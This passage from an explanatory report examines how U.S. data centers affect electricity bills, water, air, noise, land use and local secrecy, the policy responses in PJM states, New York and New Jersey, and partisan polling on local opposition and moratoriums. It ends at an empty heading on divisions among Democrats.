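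Monitoring Analytics attributes 46 percent of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centers, or $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion. Businesses, including the data centers, pay part of that. For the first half of 2026, Monitoring Analytics estimated that data centers added $11.11 per MWh through the capacity market, about a tenth of the total wholesale cost of $114.50. If a utility passed this on in full, a household with average American electricity use would pay about $115 more a year, or nearly $10 a month.

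The monitor's estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without data centers. Some power plants might have closed, and then the price would not have fallen as far. But the estimate also leaves out any effect that data centers had on energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) points out. Wholesale costs rose by about $38 per MWh from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and energy accounted for more of that increase ($23) than capacity did ($13). It would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to data centers. January was by far the most expensive month, at $191 per MWh.

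Unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in capacity costs that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM customers are due to start paying those costs in June 2027.

Kay and colleagues simulated the country's power markets hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers, and also found that data centers had raised wholesale prices, by 2 to 6 percent on average. They project that the increase could reach 20 percent by 2028 if developers build a moderate amount, and 50 percent if they build most of what they propose and run it at high utilization. The 2021 to 2025 simulations use the same power plants in both cases, so they leave out any plants that companies built because they expected more demand. Watten and colleagues consider such plants an important reason growth can lower prices in the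 long run.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models how household electricity costs in Texas would change if developers built all 371 announced projects, a total of 38.9 GW, by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $14 a month for a household with average national electricity use. Wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges caused the other 32 percent. Because developers cancel many announced projects, the full increase is unlikely by 2030.

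The PJM figures and the studies of household prices don't necessarily conflict, because studies that compare states or utilities with one another can miss a cost that rises for 13 states at once. Watten and colleagues checked for effects on neighboring states and found nothing significant, but their method worked poorly for that test. They also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Data centers probably made little difference to the average American household's bill before 2025, but they have probably raised bills in PJM since then.

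### New York

PJM's numbers do not apply in New York because the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs a separate capacity market. The highway study doesn't help much either, because it compares states within the same region and treats New York as its own region. Its estimate therefore comes almost entirely from other states. Meeks and colleagues found larger price increases in states that, like New York, have opened their electricity markets to competition.

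Data centers are unlikely to have raised New York's bills much so far, because few large ones have opened. Only about 500 MW of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, began operating in the state in the past decade, according to NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), by the grid operator's independent market monitor. The utility National Grid says bills are rising mainly because of the cost of modernizing the grid, parts of which are nearly a century old (Energy Central's *New York Utility Says Queue for Large Power Users Has Tripled*). National Grid has an interest in justifying that spending, but the small number of data centers supports its claim.

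The requests are far larger. In 2022, NYISO's interconnection queue held six large projects totaling about 1 GW. By July 2025 it held 29, totaling about 6 GW, and NYISO expected roughly 2.5 to 4 GW of that to be on the grid by 2035. By March 2026 the queue had doubled to more than 12 GW. Hochul's order attributes a similar total in May to data centers, but the monitor's count includes factories, so the order may overstate the data centers' share.

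NYISO cannot predict how many of these projects developers will build. According to NYISO MMU, the state could run short of power if the grid operator leaves the proposed projects out of its plans and they are built, but ratepayers could pay for unneeded power plants and lines if it includes them and they aren't. Developers of most of the large projects in the queue have said they don't plan to build their own power plants or cut their use at peak times, so these projects would add to demand when power is scarcest.

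The monitor recommends that NYISO report how much new demand each part of the grid can handle, and that it not buy power in advance for projects that may never be built. Data centers that agree to cut their use at peak times would get a faster and cheaper connection. NYISO can't make all these changes alone, because local utilities sign the connection agreements. The PSC has opened a case on how to connect large customers, and it acknowledges that utilities have difficulty planning for them, according to NYSEIA's *Comments on Interconnecting Large Loads* (2026), a filing by the state's solar industry association. The Act also has provisions on electricity rates, and state officials have proposed a Grid Acceleration Fund.

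### Large-load tariffs and deposits

A large-load tariff mainly protects other customers from the cost of new wires and from the risk that a data center uses less power than it promised. It can require a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, and a deposit before the utility starts building. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long contracts, according to Watten and colleagues.

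The protection ends with the contract. Suppose the data center in the invented example signed for 15 years, but the utility needed 30 years to pay off the equipment. If the data center left when its contract ended, the households could owe $60 a year for the remaining 15 years. A deposit would cover losses only up to its amount.

State tariffs can also fail to cover some costs on the high-voltage grid, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets the rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wants federal regulators to put customers that connect directly to that grid in a separate customer class so that they pay for their connections (Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?*). A tariff also does not address wholesale prices unless it requires the data center to add to the power supply or use less power at peak times.

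### Bringing their own power

Requiring data centers to supply their own power addresses wholesale prices more directly. The power plant has to be new, because a data center that buys the output of an existing one leaves less for everyone else. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase in household costs by almost half, from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. Turbines for new gas plants are badly backlogged, however, so a rush to build can raise the cost of power plants for other customers. If the data center keeps its grid connection as a backup, the utility also still has to maintain the wires.

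PJM's monitor proposes to take data centers out of the regular capacity auction. Those that don't arrange their own power would buy capacity only from new power plants, through a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Households would no longer pay for capacity that PJM bought for data centers that might not open. The proposal doesn't cover the effect on energy prices before the new plants are running. In July 2026, PJM was preparing a different plan, a one-time auction to buy about 6.8 GW, the shortfall from its last regular auction (Utility Dive).

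Watten and colleagues, who found that data centers lowered bills, write that if the equipment shortages are temporary, regulators could also avoid price increases by delaying data centers' connections or charging them the extra cost.

### New Jersey's three laws

On July 7, 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, a PJM state, signed three laws on electricity costs (T&D World, *New Jersey Governor Signs Data Center Fair Share Act*). One of them, the Data Center Fair Share Act, directs state regulators to create a separate rate class for data centers that use at least 50 MW. When the grid is strained, these data centers must cut their use before households lose any service, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026). They must also provide a financial guarantee to protect other customers if a project fails. Another program lets a large new customer offset its capacity needs by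 paying other people to use less.

Accounts differ on whether New Jersey's law requires data centers to bring their own clean power. A State of New Jersey release uses the word "incentivizing." New Jersey Policy Perspective's *New Jersey Will Hold Data Centers Accountable for Cost Increases* (2026), a statement from a research group that supports the law, calls this a requirement, as does a later State of New Jersey release.

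One of the other two laws ends a bonus on the profits that utilities earn from transmission lines. The other requires state approval for some transmission projects, according to Global Transmission's *New Jersey increases transmission oversight in affordability push*. The Sherrill administration cites an estimate by the consultancy Synapse that its energy policies will save ratepayers more than $1 billion a year. That figure covers more than the data center law. Knapp (2026), in *Sherrill signs energy package targeting utilities and data centers*, cautions that the long-term savings are not yet known.

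New Jersey's new rates don't apply to data centers that use less than 50 MW. The state also can't stop data centers elsewhere in PJM from raising the capacity price its residents pay.

### Company pledges

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The pledge calls on them to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of the related power plants and grid equipment, according to the consultancy Stout. If they did all of this with new power plants, they would cover most of the costs described above. But the pledge doesn't cover developers that did not sign, and it doesn't change how a utility or grid operator divides its costs.

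Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. A company there can pay every charge on its own bill and still raise the capacity price for everyone else, because PJM buys capacity for data centers and households in the same auction.

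## What else do opponents object to, and what does the evidence show?

Higher electricity bills are only one objection to data centers, and perhaps not the most common. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes an April 2026 survey that asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share economic harm such as higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the other answers concerned AI itself.

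### Water

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes cooling as a series of loops. Air or liquid carries heat away from the servers, another fluid usually carries it out of the server hall, and outdoor equipment releases it. The outdoor equipment has the largest effect on water use. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. The operator must replace that water, and must also drain some regularly because minerals build up in what remains. A dry cooler works more like a car radiator, blowing outside air past sealed pipes so that no water evaporates.

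Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but the closed loop may be only the one that cools the servers, while a tower outside still evaporates water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana data center that recirculates its cooling water but whose owner has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather. A fully sealed system needs very little water. Masanet calculates that filling the main indoor loop of a 100 MW data center takes about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

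Cooling a data center without evaporating water takes more electricity. Google says that cooling with water instead of air cuts a data center's energy use by about 10 percent, according to Quartz (2026). The difference can be larger in summer, with Han and colleagues citing company disclosures that put it at 25 to 35 percent. Extra demand is most likely to raise other customers' costs on hot afternoons. Many power plants also use water, so a data center that switches to dry cooling may move some of its water use to a power plant. This trade-off may ease because the newest AI servers can run on warmer coolant. Masanet writes that dry cooling could be efficient in many climates if the coolant can enter at 45°C (113°F).

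Data centers use a modest amount of water nationally. U.S. data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Han and colleagues project that data centers could withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, or about 1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. They would account for 4 to 7 percent of the water that customers consume and don't return. This share is higher because data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with 12 percent for other customers.

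These estimates are rough. Masanet found that differences in method alone could change a U.S. total by a factor of about 24. Fortune also cites a Texas study that estimated 49 billion gallons for that state's data centers in 2025, nearly three times the national figure for 2023. The Texas total probably includes water that power plants use.

Data from Arizona, where water is scarce and data centers are common, give some support to the view that fears about water use are exaggerated. The sustainability group Ceres estimated that Phoenix's data centers use about 385 million gallons a year and could eventually use 3.8 billion, according to Grist. Even the larger amount would be less than half a percent of the region's water use, while farms account for around 35 percent.

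Two golf courses in the county use roughly 870 acre-feet of water a year, or about 283 million gallons, Tucson officials said, according to Government Technology. The table applies that rate to Ceres' figures and to Fortune's figure for Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon.

| Water use | Million gallons a year | Equivalent in Tucson-area golf courses |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix data centers, estimate | 385 | 3 |
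| Phoenix data centers, projection | 3,800 | 27 |
| Power plants serving Arizona data centers, projection | 14,500 | 102 |
| First Project Blue site, Tucson, original plan | 283 | 2 |
| Google, The Dalles | 355 | 2.5 |

Arizona data centers use more water per acre than golf courses, 6.3 acre-feet a year compared with 4.1, according to *Rural Industrial Water Conservation and Reuse* (2026), a fact sheet from the University of Arizona's Water Resources Research Center. However, golf courses cover far more land.

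How serious a burden a given amount of water use is depends on the place. Google's data centers in The Dalles used almost as much water as Ceres estimated for all the data centers in Phoenix, but The Dalles has only 16,000 residents. Google accounted for 29 percent of the city's water use, according to ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply*. Tech Newsday's *Google reveals how much water its datacenter at Oregon gulps* (2022) gives a lower figure for Google's use, 274.5 million gallons in 2021, which may leave out water that Google returned to the sewers.

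Annual totals also don't show how much water a data center uses on the hottest days, and a town has to build pipes and treatment plants for those days. Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day for a Wisconsin data center that would use only 23,000 on average, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). At Masanet's figure of 138 gallons a day for a home's indoor use, the average would supply 167 homes and the peak about 5,000. One such data center could take most of the spare treatment capacity of a water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people, which averaged 840,000 gallons a day in the last national survey, in 2006.

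Some communities' water systems have already reached their limit. Han and colleagues report that when a data center requested 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a water authority representative said "we just don't have the water." Developers can pay for upgrades, and one in Wisconsin is spending more than $100 million, but construction takes years. The Indiana data center may not be able to run at full capacity until its water arrives in 2031.

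Companies also offer to replace the water they use. In its *2026 Environmental Report*, Google says its projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78 percent of its freshwater consumption. Those projects are spread across 97 watersheds, so they may not help the town that supplied the water, and they don't enlarge its treatment plant.

Opposition has sometimes changed a data center's design. After the Tucson City Council rejected Project Blue, the developer promised a cooling system that uses no water and got approval from the county instead. Sarah Porter, who studies water policy at Arizona State University, told Grist that the main risk in Arizona's cities is to future growth, because water that a city commits to a data center is unavailable to another employer.

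### Air pollution

A data center's own air pollution comes mainly from diesel generators and gas turbines. Both emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Backup generators normally run only during tests and power failures, so the 316 in the Massena plan would be a concern mainly if many ran at once, as they might in a long blackout. Turbines that supply a data center's everyday power, however, can run day and night.

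The best-known case is the turbine plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that serves xAI's data centers in and around Memphis. The NAACP has sued xAI, alleging that it violated the Clean Air Act. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since added more turbines, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

The number of turbines shows how much pollution a site could produce, but how much its neighbors breathe also depends on the pollution controls, the hours of operation, the weather and what was already in the air. The best evidence would come from air monitors near homes that ran before and after the turbines started. The lawsuit may not provide this, since a court can find that a company broke permit rules without measuring anyone's exposure. A valid permit likewise doesn't prove that the air nearby is healthy.

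Some of the opponents' claims are too broad. NY Renews (2026) said that data centers put tons of pollution into the air, "at times exceeding the pollution emitted from entire cities," but gave no figures. The claim can't be true of a typical data center that buys its power from the grid and runs its generators only for tests. But such a data center can still cause pollution, because a power plant elsewhere may burn more fuel to supply it. Food & Water Watch and other New York opponents make this point in their July letter to Hochul, and argue that these plants are often in low-income, Black, Brown and Indigenous communities that already have high rates of asthma.

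### Climate

The growth of AI could add 24 to 44 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, according to a Cornell study cited in Fortune (2026). That equals the emissions of 5 to 10 million cars, but less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.8 billion metric tons the United States emits each year from energy use. It would still be a large increase from one industry while many states are trying to cut emissions.

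Data centers can also keep older power plants open. Georgia has halted plans to retire aging coal plants as electricity demand grows, according to Grist. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance told Truthdig that he had seen many proposals in the South to burn wood from forests to power data centers.

Technology companies respond that they are buying clean energy. Google has probably invested in it more aggressively than any other technology company, but its electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions still reached record levels in 2025, as Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports. Emissions from its own operations fell 2 percent while those from its suppliers rose 25 percent, according to PPC Land. Cleaner electricity for a data center does not reduce the emissions from making its chips and servers.

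Climate is a weaker reason for a local ban than water or noise. Carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever a power plant emits it, so if a developer moves a project to another state, the ban reduces emissions only if the new site has cleaner power, and could increase them if that site relies on coal.

### Noise

People who live near data centers complain mostly about a constant hum from cooling fans, transformers or turbines. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reviewed the public record on five American sites and one in Australia. In nearly every case where the pitch was known, the complaints involved a steady low tone, most often between 70 and 140 hertz, about the pitch of a deep voice. Fans can produce such a tone. At a site near Williston, North Dakota, consultants identified one at 118 hertz, which is what a six-blade fan produces at 1,180 revolutions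 per minute (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60).

Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. But low-pitched sound travels farther, bends around barriers and passes through walls more easily, so a data center can meet the limit and still be audible in people's bedrooms. At a data center in Sterling, Virginia, that runs on gas turbines, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line, below the limit of 55, but residents still reported a hum and vibrations.

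In Prince William County, Virginia, noise from Amazon data centers next to the Great Oak neighborhood reached 65 dB(A) at night. New fans, which residents estimate cost about $30 million, lowered the level by about 10 dB(A), so the noise sounded roughly half as loud. Low tones remained, and the county has since moved toward limits that give more weight to low frequencies.

In Southaven, residents measured outdoor noise levels in the 70s, while the mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70 dB(A). In a class action filed in June 2026, residents allege noise above 70 dB(A) at their property lines. The mayor says xAI has since brought the noise within the limits, but residents dispute this.

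These readings don't reliably show how loud data centers are in general. Many come from residents' own meters, and people measured the noise at different distances and times of day. Quiet data centers rarely appear in the record because nobody complains about them. Bray and Dominici found no published study of health among people living near data centers. Other research has linked low-frequency noise to annoyance and, less firmly, to poor sleep, so the complaints are plausible. Claims that data center noise causes particular diseases go beyond the evidence.

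Dry coolers save water but still need fans, so a promise to save water doesn't solve the noise problem. Cooling servers with liquid can reduce how much air fans must move. Bray and Dominici estimate that the noisiest and quietest cooling equipment differ by 15 to 30 decibels at the source, but no one has compared whole data centers that differ only in how they are cooled.

### Land and house prices

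About 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Pew figures in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In a survey reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), 49 percent of respondents said they would prefer to leave nearby land undeveloped even if a data center were its only possible use.

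The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, so data centers do not threaten the national supply, but the loss can be large for one community. The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona’s water budget* reports that the developer Tract bought 2,069 acres in Buckeye, Arizona, that had been planned for a community of more than 9,700 homes. The mayor supports the change and says the data centers will need less water than the housing would have, but the area loses a site for new homes.

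Other disputes are about the land next to the site. In Virginia, county supervisors gave up defending a rezoning that would have allowed up to 37 data centers beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, according to The Spokesman-Review. In Utah, opponents of Stratos fear for the Locomotive Springs Waterfowl Management Area near the Great Salt Lake. Truthdig describes potential habitat damage there but doesn't estimate how much. The damage would depend partly on where the developer puts roads and power lines and where the project gets its water.

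Homeowners also worry that a data center will lower the value of their houses. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner notes that Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centers than any other county in the country and is also the richest. But the county's overall wealth is weak evidence about house prices near a data center. Much of that wealth comes from well-paid jobs in and around Washington. Tax revenue from data centers benefits the whole county, while the noise affects only the nearest streets, so a house beside the cooling fans could lose value while the county average rises. A better test would compare sales near a data center with sales of similar homes farther away, before and after the developer announced the project.

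### Secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which local officials promise not to reveal a developer's identity or plans. Developers have ordinary business reasons to want one, since news of a project can raise land prices or alert a competitor. They may also give the project a code name, such as Project Blue, or buy land through a shell company, which has an unfamiliar name and little other business.

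Secrecy puts residents at a disadvantage, because they may first hear about a project days before a vote, after officials have discussed it for months. By then the developer may have settled the site, the water supply and the power contract. Secrecy can also make people suspect the worst, even when the project would do little harm.

A non-disclosure agreement doesn't usually override a state's public-records law, but it can give officials a reason to resist a request. The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use confidential and released ten years of records only after a long legal fight. The records showed that Google's use had roughly tripled since 2017.

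Secrecy also makes the industry's reassurances harder to believe. When Grist asked several companies and developers how much water their Phoenix-area sites used, none gave figures for individual sites. The city of Mesa said that large users had supplied it with about 7,800 acre-feet of extra water, but it would not name those users. Companies also rarely disclose how much water they need on the hottest day, which is the figure local water utilities most need.

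Disclosure rules are starting to change. The European Union now requires some reporting, according to Masanet. In the United States, officials and legislators have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use since January 2025. Many may never take effect, and not all are about disclosure. Annual reports from data centers already running would come too late for residents deciding whether to support a new one. Before the hearing, those residents need to know the company's name and the expected peak water and power use.

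### Opposition to AI itself

Some opponents object to more than the buildings themselves. NY Renews said in its statement on the New York vote that data centers threaten jobs and enrich a "tech oligarchy." Opponents in the Gallup survey mentioned environmental concerns more often than AI, but they may have had reasons they didn't mention.

Two bloggers disagree about how important these motives are. Masley argues that the backlash is mostly about data centers and the harms people believe they cause, and that looking for secret motives is a mistake. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that physical harm can't be the main reason, because people now object to data centers more than to coal plants, which are deadlier. It also points out that telling people about the costs and benefits changes few minds. But people respond to the harms they believe in, and they may overestimate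 those of data centers, which weakens the coal comparison. In a Pew survey cited in *The Infrastructure Divide*, 39 percent of Americans said data centers are bad for the environment and 4 percent said they are good for it.

A randomized experiment at the University of Virginia supports the view that attitudes toward AI affect opposition to data centers. Researchers compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people judged the other facilities on their advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centers partly on their opinion of the AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). A survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found that views of AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did, as Redmond Channel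 Partner (2026) reports. The survey is weaker evidence because people who live far from any existing data center may still worry that a developer will build one near them.

Other surveys point to concerns about local harm. In a November 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans, people viewed data centers much like other large industrial projects, according to Harvard's Salata Institute. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 40 percent supported having one in their area, 32 percent opposed it, and respondents cared more about quality of life than electricity prices. But opinion has changed a great deal since then.

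Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and midsummer of 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). People who used AI often were also about as likely to oppose data centers as people who never used it. Growing hostility to AI therefore doesn't explain the increase, though people who already disliked AI may have only recently begun to connect it with data centers.

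### Would opponents accept a harmless data center?

If opponents cared only about local harm, a quiet data center that used little water and covered its own costs should satisfy nearly all of them. Surveys have tested parts of this idea. Techstrong IT (2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll, people viewed data centers more favorably if the facilities generated much of their own power on site from renewable sources.

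Rules on AI may also reduce opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57 percent of likely voters would keep out a local data center that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38 percent if it came with safety guardrails. The guardrails were not about noise or water, so the difference suggests that some people care about what the computers do. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation, and mentioning the lack of rules may have made the first option sound reckless.

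Researchers at the University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Some of that 22 percent may believe that no payment could make up for the damage to their neighborhood.

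Fixing the local problems would probably win over many opponents, but not all of them. Reducing fan noise would do little for people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Blocking a local data center might not protect those jobs either, because one in another state could run the same software.

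## Does opposition cross party lines?

In most 2026 polls, a majority of Republicans and a larger majority of Democrats opposed having a data center near them. The parties differ more on whether the country should build data centers at all. Both parties have officials who want to attract data centers and officials who want to stop them.

### A data center near home

Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question since August 2025: "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" Heatmap reports that 44 percent were in favor and 42 percent against in the first poll, and that 52 percent were opposed in a later one. Opposition reached about 70 percent in May 2026, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026), and was 75 percent in a mid-August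 sample of 2,045 voters, according to TechRadar (2026).

In the August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 percentage points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans, according to Common Dreams. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports an opposition margin of 63 points among rural voters. It also reports that 4 percent of all voters strongly supported a local data center, down from 13 percent a year earlier.

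The rise probably isn't limited to one pollster's results. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* shows that opposition to a data center "in or near" the respondent's community rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026.

The strength of opposition also differs by party. In its March 2026 survey, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Majorities in every party did, but 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans. Opposition was higher in the South and Midwest than in the East and West, which suggests that party affiliation alone does not explain it.

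Some other surveys found smaller majorities of Republicans opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19 and gave them the option of neither supporting nor opposing new data centers in their area. A quarter chose that option, and 54 percent of Republicans were opposed. University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found 52 percent of Republicans opposed, as they write in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

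A POLITICO poll from July is the main exception. It found that 33 percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 53 percent of Kamala Harris's voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). In January the figures were 26 and 33 percent. Opposition grew in both groups, but the gap between them widened from 7 points to 20. In *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, Long and Blaeser (2026) describe opinion as increasingly polarized. If that continues, data centers could become a more ordinary partisan issue.

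### In general, and for a pause

Voters object more to data centers that would be built closer to home. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7. Fifty-three percent opposed building data centers in the United States, 65 percent opposed building them locally, and nearly three-quarters opposed building them on property near their homes. Thirteen months earlier, 14 percent had opposed building them nationally. Mentioning AI in the questions made little difference.

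On the national question, about half of Republicans supported construction, compared with fewer than a quarter of Democrats. An August poll of 760 likely Pennsylvania voters found a similar divide. The Inquirer (2026), which sponsored the poll with the New York Times and Siena University, reports that six in ten respondents did not want the country to build data centers for AI, but just over half of Republicans did.

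In the second half of May, Heatmap Pro asked 4,118 registered voters about a national moratorium on data centers. Fifty-five percent of Republicans supported it and 28 percent opposed it, according to Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*. This is hard to reconcile with a Change Research poll from a month earlier, in which half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally. Some Republicans may want data centers built, but only after officials have written rules. Others may agree to whatever a pollster proposes, and the two samples may also have differed.

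In a New Jersey poll, 65 percent of voters favored a temporary halt to data center construction until the state builds more power plants, and 32 percent opposed one (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). Support was strong in both parties. A union of operating engineers, whose members work on construction sites, sponsored the poll, and its wording presents power plants as the solution.

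The best evidence on New York's moratorium is a Siena Research Institute (2026) poll of 1,120 registered voters, taken June 17 to 23, about two weeks after the Legislature passed the Act. Interviewers asked whether "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers" would be good or bad for New York. Forty-six percent said good, 21 percent said bad, and a third were in the middle or had no opinion. Supporters were a plurality, although WSHU (2026), a public radio station, called them a majority. Republicans called the moratorium good by 40 to 27 percent, but the sample included only about 250 of them, so that margin could be off by 10 points or more.

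The results hardly varied by region. Forty-five percent of upstate voters and 46 percent of New York City voters said the moratorium would be good, although most of the disputed projects are upstate. A separate Siena poll of Long Islanders found 47 percent in favor and 19 percent against, according to Newsday. Ideology mattered more than party. Sixty-seven percent of liberals called the moratorium good, compared with 39 percent of moderates and the same share of conservatives.

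| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April | Oppose building locally | 73–76% | – | 53–55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose building locally | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| UMass, in Talking Points Memo, August | Oppose building locally | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| Change Research, April | Support building nationally | 23–24% | 29–30% | 47–52% |
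| Heatmap, May | Support a national moratorium | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| Siena Research Institute, June | New York's moratorium is good for the state | 53% | 40% | 40% |

The ranges come from Change Research's two question wordings. New York's moratorium looks less popular than the national one partly because Siena let respondents choose a middle option.

Many Americans are unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, according to *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), a September report from the Pew Research Center. A campaign could still sway them in either direction.

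### Reasons and remedies

Gallup did not break down opponents' reasons by party, so the best comparison comes from an earlier Pew Research Center (2026) survey, conducted January 20 to 26. Pew asked whether data centers were mostly good or bad for five things, and counted independents with the party they lean toward.

| Mostly bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 50% | 31% | 19 |
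| Household energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Neighbors' quality of life | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Jobs in the area | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 15% | 10% | 5 |

Democrats were more negative than Republicans about every item on the list, but people in both parties worried about much the same things. The largest gap was on the environment. Few people in either party thought data centers were bad for jobs or tax revenue, the two benefits developers most often promise.

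Republicans and Democrats may describe the same concern differently. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a data center complex, while farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights. A water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, who shares the farmers' concerns, ran for county commission there as a Republican (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In the conservative outlet The Blaze, *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections* presents the issue as large companies taking rural land. It reports that a volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, which Trump won by 41 points, turned down a $250,000 donation from Google.

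Although majorities support a moratorium when asked about it alone, many people prefer conditions on building. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, tested two replies to the argument that data centers bring jobs and help the country compete with China. The reply that they should be built with protections for consumers and the environment had net support of 44 points, while the reply that construction should be slowed or stopped had net support of only 4. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October poll, which found that companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm.

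New Yorkers have similar preferences. In a July poll for the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, 59 percent would require data centers to take steps to keep energy prices from rising (*Opinion Poll 2026*). None of these polls clearly compares the parties' preferred remedies. On AI in general, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

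### The split among Republicans

Trump is the industry's most prominent Republican supporter. In August he said of a big data center, "I would absolutely want it," if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get one. In May, Governor Mike Kehoe of Missouri celebrated a $15 billion Google project in New Florence, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in a very conservative county. Residents were already suing the county over an Amazon data center proposed across from the Google site. Sabrina Cope, who organizes with Preserve Montgomery County, told Heatmap that her neighbors were "turning up their nose" at the White House's support for such projects.

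Other Republican officials have sided with the opponents. Sid Miller, the agriculture commissioner of Texas, called for a moratorium, and Representative Nancy Mace supports a pause in South Carolina. Most Republicans in Congress instead prefer the pledge technology companies signed at the White House in March to pay for their own power, according to Long and Webb (2026) in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*.

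Two Republicans on Long Island disagreed as well. In July the town of Brookhaven, led by Supervisor Dan Panico, was considering an 18-month moratorium, and Panico wanted state lawmakers to support a regional approach to choosing sites. Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive and Republican candidate for governor, opposed a statewide moratorium as "too broad." He said it would make New York less competitive and that a community that wants a data center should be able to have one (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The two positions overlap, since Blakeman's would still let a town reject a data center.

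### The split among Democrats

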